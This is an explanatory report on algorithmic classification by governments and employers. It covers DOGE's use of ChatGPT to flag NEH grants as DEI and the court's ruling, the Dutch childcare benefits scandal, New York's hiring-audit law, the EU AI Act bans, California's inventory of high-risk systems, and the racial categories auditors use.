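
Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings in a spreadsheet that listed 1,057 grants as DEI. He changed every staff rating of low, medium or high to "Yes", so a grant that staff had thought barely relevant looked the same as one they had thought central. The keyword list was in a separate, earlier spreadsheet, but Fox confirmed that he had searched every description for its words.

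The 1,057 is therefore not the number of grants to which ChatGPT answered yes. According to American Council of Learned Societies, neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged about 400 other grants. If all of those were among the 1,162 that ChatGPT assessed, it answered yes to roughly 760, and the other 300 or so of the 1,057 came from the staff ratings.

| Who flagged the grant | Grants (estimate) | What DOGE did |
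|---|---|---|
| NEH staff | 300 | Marked it DEI and ended it |
| ChatGPT only | 760 | Marked it DEI and ended it |
| Nobody | 400 | Treated it as wasteful unless it suited the administration; spared about 40 |

A "no" from ChatGPT therefore did little to protect a grant, since about nine in ten of the unflagged grants ended as well. A "yes" was enough to end one. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep, which was mostly for projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

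Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, tried to save some of the others. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that the projects his staff had marked "N/A" were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI". He argued that there was no reason to cancel a project if the explanation in the spreadsheet showed no DEI component. He did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

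The people who lost their grants could not dispute the label, because the letters didn't mention it. Fox drafted the letters with a DOGE lawyer, typed McDonald's signature and sent them from an account outside the agency's email system. The letters cited the president's agenda and an executive order that, according to the plaintiffs, didn't mention the NEH. One letter went to the historian Benjamin Holtzman, who was writing a book about resistance to white supremacists. He said in his complaint that the grant's terms had barred him from teaching, which left him with no other income.

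### Whose classification was it?

McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment, because the government had punished grantees for a viewpoint and for their association with the Biden administration. They also violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because the government had ended grants on the basis of race, religion, sex and other traits. McMahon also found that Congress had given DOGE no authority over the agency's grants.

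The government didn't deny ending grants for their perceived connection to DEI. It argued that an elected administration may set priorities, reduce waste and reward merit, and need not pay for every kind of speech. Those are legitimate aims in general, and the judge accepted that a new administration may change what it funds in future. But Fox and Cavanaugh had not read a single application, so they could not assess merit. Congress had also told the agency to support work on minority and tribal cultures and to give "particular regard" to underrepresented scholars, yet DOGE had counted both against a project.

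The government also suggested that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and copied the explanations into its lists word for word. Fox described the answers as an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers could name one grant that he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. McMahon also noted that lawyers who file briefs with citations invented by AI can't escape punishment by blaming the software.

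The government argued that the court could not treat the grantees as one class without checking whether each project really was DEI, though its own officials had not checked this. The judge replied that the label's accuracy didn't matter: "Once that label attached, the grant was marked for termination." By her reasoning, the constitutional problem would have remained even if ChatGPT had applied Fox's definition perfectly.

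The judge ordered the government to withdraw the letters and barred it from enforcing the terminations. She did not order it to pay the grants immediately, because disputes over money owed under a grant may belong in another court. Her ruling comes from a trial court, so other judges don't have to follow its reasoning about AI.

### Nationality and the Dutch childcare benefit

The Dutch childcare benefits affair lasted more than a decade and involved the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts. The authority paid parents an advance towards childcare, and parents had to pay part of the cost. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her whole share, the authority reclaimed the benefit for the entire year. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. The affair harmed tens of thousands of families, and the cabinet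 resigned over it in January 2021.

From 2013 the authority also used a model that learned from earlier applications to score new ones for risk. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), an official then reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, knowing only that the model had rated each family a risk, not why.

One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The tax authority had a reason to ask about a foreign parent's status, because only those living in the country lawfully could receive the benefit. But lacking Dutch nationality was a poor proxy for not being entitled, since it was also true of every foreign parent living there lawfully. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

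Officials also used nationality without the model. When they suspected some Ghanaian nationals of fraud, they called up the records of all applicants with that nationality. They had also kept data they no longer needed on the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens.

### "Intent or gross negligence"

A parent who owed the authority money could normally ask for a payment plan based on what she could afford. After two years of payments, the authority would stop collecting the rest. Parents whose files carried the label "intent or gross negligence" could not get such a plan and had to repay everything. They also could not enter voluntary debt settlements, in which creditors agree to accept part of what they are owed.

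The label describes a state of mind, so an official should have needed evidence of what the parent knew or intended. In practice, staff often assigned it based on the size of the debt. According to Dutch press reports, it was more or less automatic for debts above €3,000. The invented benefits agency made the same substitution when it treated any overpayment as fraud.

The size of the debt depended heavily on the authority's own recovery rule. Suppose childcare costs €10,500 a year, of which the benefit covers €9,000 and the parent should pay €1,500. She can prove that she paid €1,300, so €200 is missing. Under the all-or-nothing rule she owes the full €9,000, which is three times the limit, and her file says "intent or gross negligence". If the authority instead reduced the benefit in proportion to the missing costs, she would owe

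€9,000 × 200/10,500 ≈ €171

and would not get the label. Her conduct and her intentions are the same in both cases.

When the government later reviewed the files, it found the label unjustified in the great majority of cases. The review was limited because officials had often recorded no reasons and a parent's intentions are hard to establish years later. But the authority was responsible for justifying the label, and a large debt was not evidence of intent.

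### Who answered for the label

In both affairs, the people involved could attribute the decision to someone or something else. McDonald told Fox in an email that "it's your decision" whether to stop funding a project, but later testified that he had been the "final decider". The email is better evidence because he wrote it before anyone had sued. Fox had told McDonald that he was under "pressure from the top". Cavanaugh admitted that the White House had applied no such pressure and called the message a tactic to speed things up. In court, the government argued both that McDonald had made the decision and that ChatGPT had done the classifying.

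Dutch officials more often pointed to the law. Staff reclaimed whole years of benefit because they believed it required them to, and judges upheld their decisions for the same reason. The model also shifted some responsibility, because an official who receives a high score without reasons can neither defend it nor easily reject it. In its 2020 report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a parliamentary committee criticised the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the judges. Spreading the blame this way seems fair, but it left no single decision that a court could reverse, so the state had to set up a compensation scheme to examine families' cases one by one.

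Human review of a label achieves little if the reviewer cannot remove it. People inside both agencies objected, but this changed nothing at the time. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the Dutch benefits office, wrote a memo concluding that the office had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

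### Would they have done the same without software?

Historians ask whether eugenic and racial categories were only pretexts, and the same question applies here. In the American case, much of the evidence suggests that the DEI label was a pretext. Fox had his keyword list before he submitted any grants to ChatGPT, and McDonald understood the aim to be "a clean slate" after the Biden years. About 400 grants that nobody had labeled DEI were considered for cancellation, and most of them ended. By the estimate above, ChatGPT alone supplied the label for only about half of the terminations, and most of those grants would probably have ended anyway. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, however, describes AI as the means by which DOGE identified grants on race, sex or ethnicity.

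The objection is stronger still in the Dutch case. The best-known victims were more than 200 families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. The tax authority stopped their payments because it suspected the agency, not because the risk model had selected them. An advisory committee under the former minister Piet Hein Donner found "institutional bias" in how officials treated them. A clerk could have applied the all-or-nothing rule and the €3,000 limit without machine learning. The model matters for the narrower reason that it made nationality part of the routine selection of families for checks, so no official had to decide in each case to treat a foreigner with more suspicion.

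Software made the review faster. NEH staff received their instructions on 7 February and their ratings went to DOGE on 13 March, so they had about five weeks. An email of 17 March, among the exhibits ACLS published, had Fox's combined spreadsheet attached. He had therefore finished with ChatGPT and merged its answers with the staff's within about four days. The letters went out some three weeks after the first meeting. Adam Wolfson, who later became the agency's acting chairman, could remember only "a couple" of terminated grants in his roughly two decades there.

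Fox and Cavanaugh could have cancelled 1,400 grants just as quickly without reading anything, but ChatGPT let them attach a sentence of explanation to each one. A keyword search would hardly have produced a reason for ending a grant to a metalwork museum. They had looked at each grant's short description, its size and how much money remained, but the "DEI Rationale" column in the spreadsheet that reached McDonald made it look as though someone had considered every project. When lawyers took McDonald through examples at his deposition, he agreed that several explanations made no sense.

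The same column later helped the plaintiffs, who could quote ChatGPT's explanations word for word. Officials who cancel grants on a private hunch leave much less evidence. Some evidence was still lost, because Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald used the messaging app Signal, which automatically deleted their messages. McMahon refused to penalise the government for this, as the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone meant to destroy evidence. Dutch parents had far less evidence to use, and when some of them obtained their files in 2019, many pages were blacked out.

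## Audits required by law: what they measure and what they leave out

The Dutch parents and the American grantees got their evidence only after they had lost money. Lawmakers can instead require organisations to test their classifiers regularly and publish the results, even if no one has complained. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that New York City was the first to do this for commercial products, with a law on hiring software. The European Union has gone further and banned some kinds of classification.

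### New York's impact ratio

New York's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer in the city may use an automated tool to hire or promote people only if an auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. In the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), the city told auditors to calculate a selection rate for each sex and for each racial or ethnic group on a standard federal list. They then divide each rate by the highest one:

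impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software selects 40 of the men and 36 of the women for interview. The impact ratio for women is their selection rate divided by the men's, 0.36/0.40, or 0.90. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though one of them calls this "four-fifths rule" only a rule of thumb. The New York law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer who publishes a ratio of 0.30 has complied as fully as one who publishes 0.90.

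Now suppose the developers trained the software to find people like those "rated highly by past managers". Those managers may have rewarded ability, or they may have rewarded staff who stayed late and never argued. The ratio is 0.90 either way, because it compares how often men and women were selected and doesn't measure whether the people selected can do the job. Software that picked applicants at random would usually score close to 1.

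Some tools give each applicant a score instead of selecting anyone. For these, auditors count how many people in each group scored above the median. Many employers interview far fewer than half of their applicants, and the gap between groups at that higher cutoff can be very different from the gap at the median.

| Applicants counted | Men (of 100) | Women (of 100) | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
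| Above the median score | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Among the 20 highest scores | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |

An employer who interviews the top 20 in this example would publish the first row.

### What employers published

The city keeps no public list of the audits, so Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching for them. They found 116 audits in 44 reports from the law's first 16 months. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, always in a comparison involving race. Local Law 144 let those employers keep using their tools, although a rejected applicant could still sue under discrimination law.

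Many of the published numbers are hard to interpret. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible because no group can be selected at a higher rate than the most-selected one. Auditors may pool applicants from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Auditors with too few real applicants may use test data, as in 16% of the reports. Some auditors had a computer generate applicants' scores at random, so those results don't show how the tool treats anyone.

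Missing data is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave such people out of the ratio. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants are missing and all of them belong to one group, that group's true selection rate lies between

selected / (applicants + x) and (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

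In the example above, suppose another 20 people applied without stating their sex. If all 20 were women and the software rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 36/120, or 30%, and their impact ratio would be 0.75. If the software had selected all 20, the rate would be 56/120 and the ratio 1.17. By the same reasoning, 70% of the ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the people who left the question blank are unlikely to have all belonged to the same group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

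### How many employers comply?

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap doesn't show how many companies are breaking it. In an earlier search, Wright and colleagues found only 13 separate audit reports. They used the term "null compliance" because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that publishes no audit is breaking the law or isn't subject to it.

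Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, is the most important factor, or overrides other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides whether its own tool meets this definition, so a company whose recruiters look at a score alongside a CV can conclude that the law doesn't apply, even if the recruiters almost always follow the score.

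New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli examined New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, in December 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city had found one. Those counts come from a compliance guide, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), not from the Comptroller's report. The Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that applicants often don't know when AI has screened them. That makes complaints a poor way to find violations. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, reports that the city has promised to adopt most of his recommendations.

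### What the European Union bans

In New York, an employer may use almost any target as long as it publishes the ratios. The EU's AI Act instead prohibits certain classifications, however accurate they are. Four of the bans in its Article 5 concern categories of people.

| Banned practice | Main limits of the ban |
|---|---|
| Social scoring, which rates people on their behaviour or personality over time | Applies only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or treatment out of proportion to the behaviour |
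| Predicting that someone will commit a crime | Applies only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Inferring race, political opinions, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation from biometric data, such as a face | Exempts some labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired data |
| Inferring emotions from biometric data at work or in education | Exempts medical and safety uses |

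The ban on social scoring depends mostly on the consequence rule, so the same score may be legal in one setting and illegal in another. The ban on inferring traits from faces concerns the category itself. It would stop an organisation from using a program to label strangers' photographs as "bisexual", but it does not cover "loser" or "debtor", which were also ImageNet categories. The ban on predicting crime depends heavily on the word "solely", so an authority that used a score like COMPAS could argue that a judge also considered the facts of the offence.

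For other uses that the Act classes as "high-risk", suppliers must instead manage risks, document their systems and make human oversight possible. Article 10 also requires them to consider their assumptions about what their data "are supposed to measure and represent". A supplier of hiring software would therefore have to consider whether managers' ratings represent ability, which auditors in New York don't have to do. But under the Act, the supplier is the first to judge whether its own answer is adequate.

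These duties do not apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties would have begun. The current dates are as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including the four above |
| 2 December 2026 | Two further bans added by the amendment |
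| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

The first and last dates come from Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the date of the new bans comes from the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, and the list of stand-alone uses comes from the National Law Review. Data Protection Report explains that the delay gives a European committee time to write technical standards. A supplier that follows the published standards will count as complying unless someone shows otherwise. Much will therefore depend on whether the committee tells suppliers how to justify a target.

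### How California went from zero to six

"High-risk" is also a value judgment, since somebody has to decide which decisions matter enough to count. In 2023 California's legislators required an annual inventory of the high-risk automated systems that state agencies use. They defined these as systems that assist or replace human decisions with "a legal or similarly significant effect", including decisions about housing, education, jobs, credit, health care and criminal justice.

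For the first inventory, 198 of 204 agencies replied and none reported a high-risk system, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). Seventeen months later, under the same legal definition, the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) listed six such systems in use.

| System | Agency | What it does |
|---|---|---|
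| COMPAS | Prisons | Rates prisoners' needs, to choose rehabilitation programmes |
| California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA) | Prisons | Predicts a felony arrest within three years of release |
| Parole violation and discharge tool | Prisons | Recommends sanctions, and whether to end parole |
| Proctorio | State university | Flags possible cheating in online exams |
| Turnitin | State university | Estimates whether AI wrote a student's essay |
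| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Unemployment benefits | Ranks claims by risk of fraud |

The news organisation CalMatters (2025) reported that the benefits agency was already using Thomson Reuters fraud scores in 2020, when it paused payments to 1.1 million people over the Christmas holidays. The state later confirmed that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate. *California Admits Using High-Risk AI*, a later CalMatters story carried by KQED, gives 600,000 as the number of people whose payments stopped. On either figure the effect was significant in the ordinary sense, yet the agency at first told the state that it used no high-risk system.

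Each agency decides whether its own systems meet the definition. For the second inventory, the technology department interviewed only agencies that had reported a system, so it was unlikely to find unreported ones. After the interviews, six of these agencies withdrew seven systems. Most of the withdrawals look reasonable, such as those of a cybersecurity program and two tools for traffic research. The Department of Rehabilitation withdrew a system for "case services" modelling because, it said, the system used only compilations of data, which the law exempts. An outsider can't check that claim from the inventory.

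The category's boundaries are still unclear. The technology department says the six areas named in the law don't include tax. They don't include unemployment benefits either, but the benefits agency reported its system under a heading of its own, and the department accepted the report.

The inventory is useful because it states what some of the scores predict and how they affect prisoners. Prisoners with the highest CSRA score, 5, cannot enter certain programmes that prepare people for release, and parole officers must supervise them more closely. The safeguards listed by the prison service include a university's revalidation of the scoring, but none addresses the difference between being arrested and committing a crime. The prison service cannot change an automated score. A prisoner who disputes one has to appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record. The county can correct a wrong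 entry but does not decide what the score predicts.

A seventh system, still in development, will use an OpenAI model to judge whether cannabis packaging is "attractive to children". The cannabis regulator tested it on hundreds of images and found that its answers were very similar to those of staff inspectors. The test shows that the model can match the inspectors' judgments, but finding out whether the packaging attracts children would require studying children.

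### Auditors sort people too

To calculate an impact ratio, an auditor has to put each applicant into a racial group. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, 2023) summarises a study that Abdu carried out with Irene Pasquetto and Abigail Jacobs. They examined 60 papers on race published between 2018 and 2020 at a leading conference on fairness in computing. The papers used 14 different sets of racial categories. The most common set, used in 11 papers, contained only Black and white or close equivalents. Only about a fifth of the papers gave a reason for their choice of categories, and some of those reasons were technical, such as making the computation easier.

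The choice of racial categories can determine whether an auditor finds a gap. Suppose hiring software selects 40 of 100 white applicants, 15 of 50 Black applicants and 25 of 50 Asian applicants. If the audit combines Black and Asian applicants into one group, that group's selection rate is 40%, the same as the rate for white applicants. If the audit counts them separately, it finds that the software selected only 30% of Black applicants.

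| Categories the auditor uses | Selection rates | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white | 30%, 40% | 0.75 |
| Non-white, white | 40%, 40% | 1.00 |
| Black, white, Asian | 30%, 40%, 50% | 0.60 |

An employer who could choose the categories after seeing the results would choose the second row. New York prevents this by requiring the federal list of categories. But auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and they have often left out Native Americans and Pacific Islanders.

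Abdu points out that different problems may need different categories, because the groups that face discrimination vary from place to place. For example, a study of how well cameras recognise faces may need to group people by skin tone rather than race. Researchers should at least explain why they chose their categories. The 60 papers come from one conference in its early years, so later work may do this better.

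Given the history of racial registers in Virginia and South Africa, some people would prefer that nobody record race at all. In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) take the dangers of recording it seriously, but explain that almost every method of detecting algorithmic discrimination requires data on who belongs to which group. A model can discriminate through facts correlated with race, and without data on race, much of this discrimination is likely to stay hidden. A company may even prefer not to know whether its model discriminates, since the evidence could make it liable.

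Auditors can ask people for their demographic details, which gives the most accurate answers, but many won't reply, as in New York. They can also have annotators judge from photographs or names, or train a model to guess. Guessing is easy and common, but it is the method most likely to be wrong. Andrus and Villeneuve warn that guessing defines people without their knowledge, and that any record of demographic details may later be used for other purposes, including discrimination.

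An auditor differs from a registrar like Walter Plecker mainly in that the auditor's label need not affect the person labeled, whereas Plecker's decided whom a person could marry. This holds only if the auditor keeps the data away from the people who make decisions. For example, the journalists who audited Amsterdam's welfare model sent in their code and got back only totals. European law has long restricted the collection of data on race, but the 2026 amendment widened the legal grounds for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

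### Auditing the objective

Most existing tests start from the target an organisation has already chosen. *Measuring What Matters* found that of 367 published measures of fairness, 321 assess the model or its output. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) proposes that auditors also examine the objective. They would record who chose it, which alternatives were considered, and why each proxy represents the goal. They would also establish who controls the system, who bears the consequences of its errors, and who can challenge a result. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that otherwise an audit can give authority to a political choice that nobody examined, which they call "bias laundering".

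Auditors can already do part of this. Suppose the employer in the New York example says that its software finds capable staff. An auditor could apply Jacobs and Wallach's tests to the managers' ratings. The auditor could then retrain the model on other evidence of good work, much as Obermeyer and colleagues replaced cost with illness, and see which applicants gain or lose an interview. The choice of target matters little in this case if the selections hardly change, but the employer has to defend that choice if they change a lot.

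Testing a target requires far more access than a New York audit. A New York auditor can calculate impact ratios from the number of applicants and selections in each group. An auditor testing a target needs individual records, the original labels and either the means to retrain the model or a supplier who must do it on request. The reasons for choosing a target may exist only in emails or in people's memories. The car-loan company's final categories, for instance, did not show the definition that its team had dropped. A law would therefore have to make organisations record each change of target and oblige staff to answer questions about it.

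Public agencies often buy their systems, so they can't hand over what their suppliers keep secret. Ragnedda and Ruiu want contracts to guarantee access to documents, change logs, incident reports and independent testing. Contracts should also say whether an agency can change supplier or shut the system down without losing essential data. A supplier worried about trade secrets could give the material to an auditor in confidence and publish only the definition of the target and the results.

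A regulator also needs the power to act on the findings. New York's experience suggests that it must be able to inspect organisations without waiting for a complaint, and to decide for itself which tools the law covers. It would also need the authority to suspend a system whose target doesn't fit its stated purpose. Organisations could respond by stating a purpose so vague that any target fits, such as "better hiring", so the regulator would need the power to reject such purposes too.

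A harder objection is that auditors have no mandate to choose a society's goals. An auditor can properly report that a benefits agency looks for overpayments and calls them fraud, but legislators should decide whether the agency pursues overpayments at all. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) urges state leaders to decide whether a system is appropriate before they discuss how to run it. A widely used framework from NIST, the US standards institute, already includes this decision, but the framework is voluntary.

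Ragnedda and Ruiu also want the people whom a system will classify to have a say in its objective before anyone uses it. The EU's AI Act only encourages this "where appropriate". Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council before the pilot, but the council could only advise, and the city went ahead despite the council's objection.
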